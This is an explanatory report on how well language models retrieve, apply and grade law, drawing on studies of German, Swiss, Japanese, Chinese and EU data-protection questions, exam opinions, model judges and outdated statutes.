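The standard search, which looks for passages by both meaning and matching words, found only 3.5% of the provisions that the solutions cite. It supplied ten passages, and a solution cites 52 provisions on average, so it could have found at most about 19%. The best of the eight search methods supplied 50 passages and found 23.9%. No method raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve reliably with any method.

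In one search method, a model read the case and named from memory the provisions it expected to apply, and a program looked them up by number. This found 9.0% of the provisions, more than twice as many as the standard search, although it did worse on state law. The researchers suspect that the wording of statutes is hard to match to a case by searching. Legal concepts that the cases raise, such as the duty of builders to show consideration for their neighbours, appear in 0.39% of the statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. Their best method therefore also searched summaries of court decisions and fetched the provisions listed with them.

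Giving the models the ideal statutes raised their scores by 2 to 6 points. Giving three of them only the names of those provisions added almost nothing, so the wording helped. But the models made little use of it, and none cited more than 41% of the solution's provisions in its opinion. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without any statutes, far more than any of the seven models scored with the ideal ones. For these exams, a stronger model helped much more than a better search. Zubaer and colleagues did not test their two strongest models with statutes, so how much the text would help them is unknown.

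The legal text helps more with questions that depend on one technical rule. On the questions to the Korean fire agency, Chae and colleagues counted 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers as correct without any legal text, 44.0% with five retrieved provisions and 59.0% with the correct provisions. GPT-4o graded its own answers, but humans agreed with its grades in 88% of cases, and in most of the others it had graded too harshly. A model may well not know how a decree measures floor area, and the text of the decree gives it that rule, whereas marks in a public-law exam also depend on spotting the issues and arguing them.

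### When extra provisions do harm

Retrieving more articles makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds irrelevant ones. In the Hokkaido study, 榊原 and colleagues raised the number of retrieved articles from 5 to 15 for the 73 statements from 2024. Recall rose from 0.71 to 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 71% to 81%, but Llama 4 fell from 79% to 74%. The extra articles seem to have distracted Llama 4 even when it had every article it needed. On those statements, it judged 39 of 45 correctly with five articles and 43 of 57 with 15. Its overall 74% was still well above the 53% it scored from memory.

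Developers therefore have to test how many articles to give each model. Retrieval is particularly likely to hurt small models. It lowered the scores of all three small models that Li and colleagues tested on GDPR cases, and the two weakest models in GPBam lost about two points with the standard search.

### When a provision is missing

A search can also return a text that looks complete but lacks the provision that decides the question. Chae and colleagues tested how models respond in that case. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that need two linked provisions, removed those that could be answered from one, and kept 3,395. One question is which definition of floor area applies to the windowless-floor rule. A model given only that rule should choose the fifth option, which says that the question cannot be answered with the information given.

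When given both provisions, the five models chose correctly in 79% to 86% of cases. When one provision was withheld, GPT-4o abstained in 72% of cases and the other four in 43% to 54%. In the remaining cases, the models picked a definition that the text they were given did not support. They had instructions to abstain if the answer was missing, and abstention was one of the options, so they probably abstained more often than they would in an ordinary chat.

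When given both provisions, GPT-4o declined to answer 13.4% of the questions and answered 1.3% wrongly. Qwen3-32B declined 4.5% and answered 9.5% wrongly. A firm that can pass declined questions to a lawyer would do better with GPT-4o.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B further on Korean legal text. Both models became more accurate from memory and when given both provisions, but they abstained less often when one was missing. A likely reason is that statutes and commentaries state rules and seldom mention that a rule is missing, so training on them makes models more likely to give a definite answer. A specialised legal model may thus be a worse choice than a general one if the search that supplies its provisions often misses some.

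The same gap can arise with the GDPR. If a search returned Article 37 but not § 38 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, a model might tell the dialysis practice with 25 employees that it needs no data protection officer. Article 37(4) mentions that national law may require one, so a model that abstains well would ask for that law. By contrast, nothing in § 548 indicates that § 566a is missing.

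### Training on the law instead of looking it up

Developers can also train a model on the law in advance. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, using questions that a language model had written from German statutes. They compared two ways of writing the questions and illustrated the comparison with § 857 BGB, under which possession passes to the heir.

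The simple method produces questions such as which provision governs the inheritance of possession. The graded method produces questions at four levels of difficulty. In a third-level example, a tenant dies and the only heir cannot travel for a few days. An acquaintance removes valuables from the flat, arguing that the heir does not possess them yet, and the model has to explain that the heir already does. Fourth-level questions require several sections of the statute at once. A second prompt then removed questions that the statute could not answer, answers that it did not support, and repetitions, which reduced the set from 31,777 question-answer pairs to 23,905.

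The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each set, which took nine or ten hours on one graphics processor. GPT-4.1 marked the models' answers to open questions about the BGB. Training on the graded set raised Gemma's score from 36.8% to 76.4% and Llama's from 39.2% to 59.2%. The simple set raised Gemma's score by only 9.8 points and lowered Llama's by 1.6. It also lowered Llama's score on questions about legal documents from the web by 7.6 points. Training on poor questions can therefore make a model worse, as Shin also found with short answers.

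The rise to 76.4% put Gemma just above GPT-5, which scored 74.7% with minimal reasoning. The gain is probably not all knowledge of the law, because the training set did not include the sections that the test questions concern, and Gemma's score on multiple-choice questions about the BGB rose by only 8.1 points. Much of the larger gain may come from learning what a good answer looks like, such as naming the section and staying close to its wording. On the questions about web documents, GPT-5 still scored far higher, at 77.2% against 54.5%.

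Bashir and colleagues did not compare training with retrieval. Shin's system offers a partial comparison, because giving it the right articles raised its accuracy by almost 16 points even after fine-tuning. Matak and Chudziak argue that retrieval is also more practical, since a developer who covers many statutes might have to retrain a model every few days to keep up with amendments, while a search system needs only the new text.

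Training and search can be combined, so that training teaches the model how to answer and search supplies the law. Some training questions would then have to come with text that lacks a necessary provision. Bashir and colleagues' filter removed every question that the supplied text could not answer, so their models never practiced abstaining.

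## How good are models' full written legal opinions?

Clients who ask a lawyer for advice usually want a written opinion that applies the relevant law to their situation and gives reasons for the result. Researchers mostly test whether language models can write such opinions by giving them law exams, because exams already come with cases and reference solutions.

### A typing mistake in four parts

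German law students write an opinion in four parts: a question, a definition, the subsumption and a result. They repeat these parts for each condition that matters.

Suppose Ben, who runs a café, means to order 10 kilograms of coffee beans online but types 100. He notices on Monday, when the seller's confirmation arrives. He sees a lawyer on Wednesday, and on Thursday he writes to the seller that he is withdrawing from the order. The seller insists on the full price.

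Under § 433(2) BGB, Ben has to pay if the contract stands. § 119(1) lets a person withdraw from a declaration that contains this kind of slip, but § 121(1) requires him to do so without undue delay. An opinion might deal with that condition like this:

1. **Question:** Ben must have withdrawn without undue delay.
2. **Definition:** Under § 121(1), this means without culpable delay. A person may take the time he needs to think and to get advice.
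3. **Subsumption:** Ben knew of the mistake from Monday. He saw a lawyer two days later and wrote to the seller the next day, so he did not put the matter off.
4. **Result:** Ben withdrew without undue delay.

A fluent writer can leave out the third part, applying the definition to the facts, without an obvious gap. For example, an opinion might say, "A person must withdraw without culpable delay. Ben withdrew without culpable delay, so he was in time." The section, definition and result are right, but the second sentence only repeats the definition with Ben's name in it. The text would read the same if Ben had taken a two-week holiday before writing to the seller, and then its conclusion would be wrong.

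### Results on 596 exam cases

In May 2026, Nagl and colleagues had 12 models write full opinions on 596 German exam cases in civil, criminal and public law. Of these, 581 came from a journal for law students and ranged from beginners' exercises to material for the state examinations, which German lawyers must pass to qualify. The team's legal experts wrote the other 15. The team also wrote 531 short questions on core legal principles, which the models answered with yes or no and a brief reason. The models could not search for legal texts.

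A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each opinion with the reference solution and gave up to 100 points:

- 20 for the result
- 15 for knowledge of definitions and legal disputes, and 15 for the subsumption
- 10 each for spotting the issues, choosing the right provisions, giving the difficult points the most space, and keeping to the four-part method
- 10 in total for organisation, language and formal care

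The pass mark of 50 converts to 4 on the 18-point German scale. A score of 70 converts to 10, which earns a distinction. The scale is strict, and about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination.

| Model | Average points, published cases | Passed, published cases | Passed, 15 new cases | Correct yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 100% | 79% |
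| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 50% | 73% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.1 | 45% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.7 | 46% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 4 | 36.1 | 4% | 20% | 77% |

The three best models passed most of the published cases, but their average marks were only 6.5 to 7.3 on the 18-point scale. A student with these marks would qualify as a lawyer, but without distinction.

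The yes/no questions hardly separate the models. Llama 4 answered almost as many correctly as GPT-5.4, but it passed 4% of the published cases, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Always answering "yes" would have been right 52% of the time. A firm that chose a model by its yes/no score could pick one that cannot write an acceptable opinion.

### Good form, weak law

The scores also show that an opinion's form reveals little about its legal quality. Nagl and colleagues published each model's score with and without the 10 points for organisation, language and formal care. These figures imply that, on the published cases, Llama 4 earned about 7.6 of those 10 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 8.4. Of the 90 points for legal work, Llama 4 earned about 29 and Gemini about 53. A reader without legal training, who can judge only the form, would see little difference between the two models' opinions.

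Weaker models were more likely to write a well-organized opinion based on the wrong provisions. This happened in 11.0% of the published cases with open-weight models and in 3.3% with the four leading commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models).

The leading models more often wrote opinions that were too long and had too little analysis. In 20.2% of the published cases, their opinions exceeded 2,000 words but earned at most half of the points for subsumption and for depth on the difficult issues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably wrote most of these, because their opinions averaged more than 2,600 words and the other two models' averaged under 1,800. Length is a poor sign of quality, and a long opinion also takes a client more time to check.

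On the short questions, the leading models applied the law to the facts correctly but gave the wrong yes or no in 4.4% of their answers. This would have misled anyone who read only the first word.

Letting a model reason at length before it writes may help only a little. Nagl and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with and without this reasoning. The reasoning version scored 3.5 points higher on the new cases and 4.1 points higher on the short questions, where it cost about 43 times as much per answer. The leading models still scored more than 20 points higher than the reasoning version on the new cases.

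### Were the published cases really unseen?

Anyone can read the 581 journal cases and their solutions online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Nagl and colleagues did not test for this. Memorising solutions would help the models on the published cases, but all the models in the table did better on the 15 unpublished ones. Those cases are also easier than full state-exam problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models had memorised solutions.

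Newer evidence suggests that strong scores don't depend on memorised solutions. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in the table, scored 76.4 out of 100 on the unpublished public-law cases of Zubaer and colleagues, who found no sign that the models they tested were reproducing the solutions. That score comes from a different marking scheme, so it doesn't measure progress since Opus 4.7. Models released since the summer of 2026 would probably do better on German exams than the table shows, but it is unknown how much better they would do on civil-law cases.

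### People, people with AI, and AI alone

Nagl and colleagues also asked 33 people to solve the 15 new cases. Fourteen were law students, seven were graduates, seven were trainees in the practical stage between the two state examinations, and five had no legal training. They had two hours per case and could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. For each task, they were randomly assigned to be allowed or not allowed to use language models of their choice as well.

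| Who wrote the opinion | Opinions | Average points | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
| People with AI | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
| Four leading models alone | 60 | 65.8 | 90% |

AI raised people's average marks in all three areas of law, from 49.1 to 62.9 points in civil law, from 50.8 to 63.9 in criminal law, and from 50.2 to 70.4 in public law. Civil law had the lowest average both with and without AI, though the differences between areas are small compared with the variation in individual marks.

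Participants could skip tasks, and the less experienced ones more often skipped those without AI. The opinions written without AI therefore came from a relatively experienced group, which may make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. The 23 people who wrote opinions both with and without AI scored an average of 13.1 points higher with it, slightly less than the overall gap of 15.7. But this comparison leaves out everyone who skipped the tasks without AI, and they may have benefited most from AI.

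Human reviewers marked 30 opinions, 15 written with AI and 15 without, without knowing which were which, and found a gap of 13.6 points between the two groups. With so few opinions, the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 30 points, so the reviewers' marks support the model judge's result but don't confirm it on their own.

It is less clear what the participants added, because their opinions with AI scored the same on average as those of the leading models alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro took under two minutes and cost less than four cents per case. The team did not record which models participants used or what they changed, so some may have improved a weak model's draft and others may have made a strong model's draft worse.

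Anyone who wants a lawyer to supervise a model's work needs to know how often the lawyer catches its mistakes. Grading the final text can't measure this, but researchers could measure it by giving lawyers opinions with known errors and counting how many errors they correct.

### Human graders disagree

A pass rate is only as reliable as the marking, and German law exams are known to be hard to mark consistently. Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* analysed 230 marks for 15 scripts. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, and Hufeld calculated that only 42% of marks would fall within one point of a script's average. A script that deserves a 5, a clear pass, could easily get a 3 from a strict grader and fail.

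The graders had a reference solution but no scheme that fixed the points for each part, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking legal answers by a member of the BenGER team. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that marking with such a scheme is more objective. However, the three people who marked each opinion for Nagl and colleagues had a detailed scheme, and their highest and lowest scores still differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

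Averaging several examiners' marks improves consistency more. Nagl's review describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent marking, a single professor's marks scored 0.58 and the average of all 17 scored 0.96.

Some of the disagreement arises because a legal case can have more than one defensible solution. In Ben's case, for example, a student could argue that nobody needs a lawyer to correct a typing mistake and that Ben should have written on Monday or Tuesday. German courts do not let examiners mark a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong. Examiners also may not count an error twice, so they have to judge the rest of such an opinion on the student's premise that the contract stands. Goethe University Frankfurt likewise tells its graders in its marking guide, the *Korrekturleitfaden*, that a well-argued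 solution can earn a good mark even if it departs from the reference solution.

### Can a model mark a model?

Model judges are cheap enough to mark thousands of opinions, and Nagl and colleagues checked theirs against human reviewers more carefully than most studies that use them. Their sample had 45 opinions on the new cases, 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Three reviewers marked each opinion without knowing who had written it.

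The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average on the 30 opinions by people and 0.64 on the 15 by models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Its marks were neither too high nor too low overall, but they typically differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on opinions by people and by 13.1 points on those by models, an error that can turn a comfortable pass into a fail.

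The team also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. They removed one reviewer at a time and checked whether that person or the judge agreed more closely with the remaining reviewers, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge was good enough to replace three of the five reviewers on opinions written by people, but none on opinions written by models, which the team mainly used it to mark. The samples were small, with each reviewer marking between 7 and 11 of the model-written opinions, but five other model judges also failed the test on these opinions.

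The pass rate also depends on the judge. Six judges marked the same opinions on the new cases, and the share that passed ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge to 88% with a large Qwen model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the model-written opinions 18 points higher than the human reviewers did. All six judges ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order, so the ranking in the first table is fairly reliable, but Gemini's 83% pass rate would have been different with another judge.

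Model judges can also favour long answers, give different marks on different runs and follow instructions hidden in the text they are marking. Nagl's review found no study that tested whether they fairly treat defensible alternative solutions or errors that follow from an earlier mistake. The BenGER team instructed the judge to treat both fairly, but when it disagreed with human graders, one common reason was that the opinion had reached its result by a different route from the reference solution.

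Results from other areas of law may not hold for civil law. *GradeLegal* (Zubaer, 2026) compared the grades that 27 models and examiners gave students' solutions, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The best result was 0.91 in public law, when the models had a sample solution and a marking scheme, and 0.60 in criminal law. The study did not include civil law.

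In June 2026 the University of Passau had human graders and three AI systems mark a practice exam in civil law. According to the university's *FAQ zur KI*, its exam course produces about 200 scripts a week, and students had complained that graders' comments were sparse and superficial. The university's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* covers 140 scripts, of which the human graders failed 23% and the AI systems failed 21%, 17% and 9%.

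On 33 scripts, the human mark differed by at least four points from at least one AI system's mark. The AI systems differed from one another by that much on only seven. A professor re-marked the scripts with the widest gaps, and in the four cases that the University of Passau describes, the professor's mark was closer to the AI systems' marks than to the human grader's. A human grader gave one student 9 points, partly for problems the student had not discussed, while the AI systems gave 2 or 3 and the professor gave 3.

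These four cases show that human graders make serious mistakes, but not that AI grading is better in general. The university picked the scripts where the human mark was furthest from the others, so it was likely to find human errors. The scripts were also written by students, and AI graders have so far marked students' work more reliably than opinions written by models.

### Exams from Zurich

The largest comparable test outside Germany, *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), uses 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. They contain 2,841 open questions. The professors' reference answers average about 250 words, so many questions cover only one part of what a German exam case would ask for.

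GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.8, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 10.0. Students' marks on these exams are not available, so it is unclear what grade a score of 70 would have earned. All of these models are now old.

The models did worse on private and criminal law than on public law, and worse on Swiss law than on international law. They also did worse on questions in German than in English. Fan and colleagues point out that the German and English questions come from different exams, so the gap may be due to the law, the language or both.

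The exams also include multiple-choice questions, where scores can depend heavily on the number of options. When Fan and colleagues changed only that number, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 69% of the time with four options and 36% of the time with 32.

Three models marked the open answers, and the lowest score counted, which limits the effect of a lenient judge. Fan and colleagues also asked three Swiss-trained legal experts to mark 50 answers independently. The experts' marks correlated at 0.70 on average and differed by about two points on a ten-point scale. When each expert was compared with the model judges in turn, the model judges were closer to the other two experts' marks in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on the expert.

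This result is much better than the BenGER judge's on opinions written by models. One plausible reason is that a 250-word reference answer leaves less room for alternative lines of reasoning than a full opinion. Taking the lowest of three judges' scores may also have helped.

### Essays from the Japanese bar exam

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, legal experts marked models' essays by hand. The study covers the written part of the exam, in which candidates must find the issues in a long story themselves. In one civil-law question, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, payable on delivery at the seller's warehouse. More events follow, and the candidate must say whether the seller can demand the price.

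GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams in three ways: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with sample answers plus the relevant articles. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the 189 essays. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam anything below 25 means instant failure. The experts rated ten essays "good" and none "excellent".

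Civil law was the worst subject for every model in every set-up. Scores ranged from 0.7 for GPT-4o given only the question to 18.3 for o3 given the relevant articles. Only one expert marked civil law, and may have been unusually strict. But private law was also among the weaker areas in Zurich, and models judging single statements from the Japanese exam did better on the Constitution than on the Civil Code.

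Supplying the articles improved the essays' citations more than their reasoning. The experts commented on 104 of the essays. They complained of missing or wrong statutes in 34% of the essays written with sample answers alone and 17% of those written with the articles as well. Complaints that an essay applied the law poorly to the facts, as the hollow opinion on Ben's order did, fell only from 31% to 28%.

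Citing more law did not make an essay more reliable either. Given only the question, o3 mentioned statutes or precedents 681 times, and 35% of these mentions were false. GPT-4o mentioned them 103 times, and 12% were false. o3's essays therefore contained almost 20 times as many false references, though a reader might well think they were better researched. When the prompt included the articles, o3's rate fell to 23%.

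The three models are far behind current ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model would write an opinion today. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly full marks on the multiple-choice part of the same exam, but that part does not require candidates to find the issues or argue a case.

### Questions from people who are not lawyers

All of these exams give the candidate a complete set of facts and a clear task, which clients often don't provide. Nagl and colleagues also told the models to leave out disclaimers and not to refer the reader to outside advice. That suits an exam, but a tenant about to miss a deadline may need that referral.

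GerLayQA, which Büttner and Habernal published in 2024, is closer to what clients ask. It collects laypeople's questions and lawyers' answers, including the tenant's question about her deposit. Testers can use it to check whether a model gives a layperson the same advice as the lawyer did. Nagl and colleagues built a new test because GerLayQA focuses on answering the question rather than on subsumption. A lawyer replying to a member of the public has no reason to write out all four parts, so the collection offers little to compare with a model's reasoning. Its answers also reflect the law when the lawyers wrote them, so a model that correctly applied a later amendment could appear to be wrong.

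## Do models use the law in force in the right country?

An answer based on a statute is correct only if the rule was in force at the relevant time and belongs to the country whose law governs the case. Exams usually make the date and country clear, but clients often mention neither.

Whether Ben can withdraw from his coffee order can depend on the country. Suppose he waits three weeks after the seller's confirmation before he withdraws. Under § 121 BGB he is too late. If his café and the seller were in Zurich, he would still be in time, because Article 31 of the Swiss Code of Obligations allows a year from when he discovers the mistake. In Vienna, he could withdraw under § 871 of the Austrian civil code only if the seller caused the mistake, should have noticed it, or heard of it in time, which roughly means before acting on the order. If the 100 kilograms were already on a lorry, Ben would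 probably have to pay, unless the seller should have realised that a small café doesn't order that much.

Ben could type the same question in the same language in all three cities, and he might well not name his country. Even if he did, it may not determine which law applies. If his café is in Berlin, the seller is in Vienna and the contract names no law, the law of the seller's country normally applies under the EU's Rome I regulation, so Austrian law decides whether his mistake counts.

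Training data can make models less likely to use current law or the law of the right country. People may have written about an old rule for decades and about its replacement for only a few months, and a model whose training ended before the amendment has no training data on the new rule. Germany also has about nine times as many people as Austria, so a model's training data probably include far more text about German contract law than about Austrian contract law.

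### A tenant's objection by email

On 1 January 2025 Germany changed how tenants may object on grounds of hardship to a notice of termination. § 574b BGB used to require a letter signed by hand, but now accepts text form, which includes email. A tenant could therefore object by email in February 2025, but a model relying on the older wording would treat the objection as invalid.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 questions like this one, drawn from the BGB and five other German statutes. A language model wrote 697 questions from successive versions of the same provisions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer removed questions that contained legal errors or where the amendment did not change the result.

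In 115 of the questions, the rule changed after the models' training data ended. The other 197 concern past events that are still governed by an older version of the rule. In one, an auditor negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, and the company lost €1.2 million. Section 323 of the German Commercial Code then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current text would wrongly award the full loss.

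The table shows how often the models reached the correct result from memory, with a web search, and with a database that returned only provisions in force on the date in the question. The figures for older law leave out 84 harder questions that need several provisions.

| Model | Questions | From memory | Web search | Dated database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | rule changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
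| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | rule changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | older version applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older version applies | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | older version applies | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Models can do worse than guessing on these questions because the researchers chose ones where using the wrong version of the law leads to the wrong result. When ChatGPT-5.1 answered questions about recent amendments from memory, none of its answers had fully correct reasoning, and it never declined to answer.

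The test was somewhat unfair to models working from memory. Their prompt required them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but it provided no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, which was arguably the right response. All five models are now old. The training data of newer models will include the 2025 amendments, but not amendments passed after their training.

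Web search helped unevenly. On the older-law questions, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) when the events took place after October 2014 than when they were earlier. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour recent pages, so that a search for a 2009 rule tends to return today's version.

### From nine Chinese statutes to one code

On 1 January 2021 China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law, the Succession Law and the Security Law. Courts have since had to apply both old and new law.

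Suppose that in 2016 Li guaranteed a friend's loan in a document that didn't specify whether the lender had to pursue the friend first. Under the Security Law, the lender could then demand the money from Li straight away. Article 686 of the Civil Code reversed this default, so a lender now normally has to sue the borrower and try to enforce the judgment first. If the lender sues Li in 2023, the old rule still applies because Li gave the guarantee in 2016. A model's answer based on Article 686 would be wrong, because Li cannot require the lender to pursue the friend first.

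Transitional rules decide which version of a law applies to events around the time it changed. For China's Civil Code, they are mainly in an interpretation that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2020. The law in force when the events happened generally governs them, with exceptions such as when the new rule better protects people's lawful rights or the old law had no rule on the point.

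One exception concerns inheritance. The Succession Law let the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place, but it did not let the children of a dead brother or sister do the same. Article 1128 of the Code now lets nieces and nephews inherit in their dead parent's place. If a woman without a husband, children or living parents died in 2019, leaving a brother and the daughter of a dead sister, the old law applies and the brother inherits everything. If she had left no brother or other heir, the interpretation would let the niece inherit under the Code, provided the estate was still unsettled when the Code took effect.

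For contracts that span the change, the court applies the law in force when the disputed performance fell due. For a lease signed in 2019 that ran until 2023, the Contract Law governs a dispute about rent for 2020, and the Civil Code governs one about rent for 2022.

### How often models choose the wrong version

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on real cases of this kind. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the earlier statutes in half of them and the Civil Code in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied.

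The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the number of provisions that the model and the court both chose, in the same version, divided by the total number that either chose. The researchers drew 100 cases of each kind at random, repeated this four times, and averaged the scores. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also reminded the model to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively.

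| Model | Civil Code applies | Earlier law applies | Earlier law applies, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The other four models showed the same gap. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from applying an earlier statute where the Code governed.

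Given the decades of writing about the old statutes, one would expect the opposite. The German results help explain this, since they show that a model gives the old rule when it has not yet learned of an amendment. The Code had been in force for years before these models appeared, so they had learned it well and seem to have applied it to all events, including those before 2021.

### Knowing the rule and forgetting to ask

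The models' mistakes do not seem to come mainly from ignorance. Huang and colleagues showed them the text of 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an earlier statute. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the transitional rules correctly. These questions offered only two options, and the prompt stated that the test was about old and new law. A case file gives no such hint, so the model has to recognize without help that the date matters.

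More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 with a lot of it, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every setting. A small Qwen model that does not reason before it answers had the best score on the old-law cases without a reminder, 0.29.

The reminder gave no rule for choosing a version, but it raised most of the reasoning models' scores several times over. A longer reminder that also summarised the transitional rules added little for some models and more for others. The researchers conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge and ability but did not use them by default. They also ran four of the models themselves and measured how uncertain each one's next-word predictions were when its reasoning discussed versions of the law. The reminders increased this uncertainty, which fits the idea that the models had been choosing the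 Code too quickly.

The researchers tested the reminder only on cases governed by earlier law, and it may push a model towards old law in cases where the Code applies, so a firm should not simply add it to its prompts. Scores for newer models suggest such a trade-off. Compared with no reasoning, medium reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the old-law cases from 0.12 to 0.41, the best of the newer models, but lowered its score on the Civil Code cases from 0.79 to 0.68. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on the old-law cases. Both models did better overall than most of the original nine but still usually missed the earlier law.

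### When "72 hours" goes out of date

The GDPR has changed little since 2018, which partly explains why models know it so well. That may soon become a disadvantage, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 33 now gives organisations 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the supervisory authority, and the proposal would extend this to 96. Organisations must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people, but under the proposal they would report only breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025).

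Suppose a thief steals an office laptop that holds the names, addresses and orders of 300 customers. The customers might receive fraudulent letters, but that risk is perhaps not a high one. Today the firm has to report the theft within 72 hours. Under the proposal it might not have to report it at all, so a model that had only replaced "72" with "96" would still give the wrong advice. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the longer deadline to make little difference to most companies, because their initial reports will be brief either way. The higher risk threshold for reporting would probably matter more.

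None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the Council also wants a 96-hour deadline, but the 72-hour rule stays in force until the Council and the European Parliament negotiate and adopt a final text. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that these negotiations cannot start until Parliament has settled its own position.

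The final text may also differ from the proposal. For example, the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, but White notes that the Council kept the existing one. A model trained on commentary from late 2025 could present the narrower definition as current law, although it may never take effect.

A separate package, Omnibus IV, is much closer to adoption. It would change the duty in Article 30 to keep records of data processing. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are currently exempt, with wide exceptions. According to Roccia, the new exemption would cover companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, within certain financial limits, if the processing is unlikely to create a high risk. The shop with twelve employees would then probably no longer need a record of its monthly payroll. Many companies that must appoint a data protection officer would still have to keep records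 of their core activities.

Roccia also wrote that the package "will enter into force over the summer", but according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026), Parliament adopted it only in late November, and the Council's formal adoption was still to come on 27 November. A model that found Roccia's article through a search could tell a firm with 600 employees that it may stop keeping records. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026) could mislead a model in the same way, because it announces the lighter duty without mentioning that it is not yet in force.

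### The other GDPR

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation that needs to process data for one of these purposes doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. A shop in Leeds that passes footage of a theft to the police can rely on this list, but a shop in Lyon that relies on its legitimate interests still has to do the weighing under Article 6(1)(f).

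The UK Act did not change the 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to the regulator. If the EU moves to 96 hours, a company with customers in London and Dublin could face two deadlines for the same breach. An answer that gives a single deadline "under the GDPR" would then be correct for only one of the two regulators.

Abandoned bills are another source of confusion. An earlier British bill would have replaced the data protection officer with a "senior responsible individual". Law firms published guides to it, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The guides are still online, and a model could mistakenly treat them as describing current British law.

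### Small countries and borrowed rules

There is little evidence that models import rules from one country's civil code into answers about another's. Huang and colleagues studied only how the law changes over time and left the choice between jurisdictions to later research. Alrajeh found no sign that models copy the GDPR's article numbers into answers about Saudi law, but a model can also import the content of a rule without its number. For example, an answer that told Ben in Zurich to withdraw "without undue delay" would apply German law without citing a German section.

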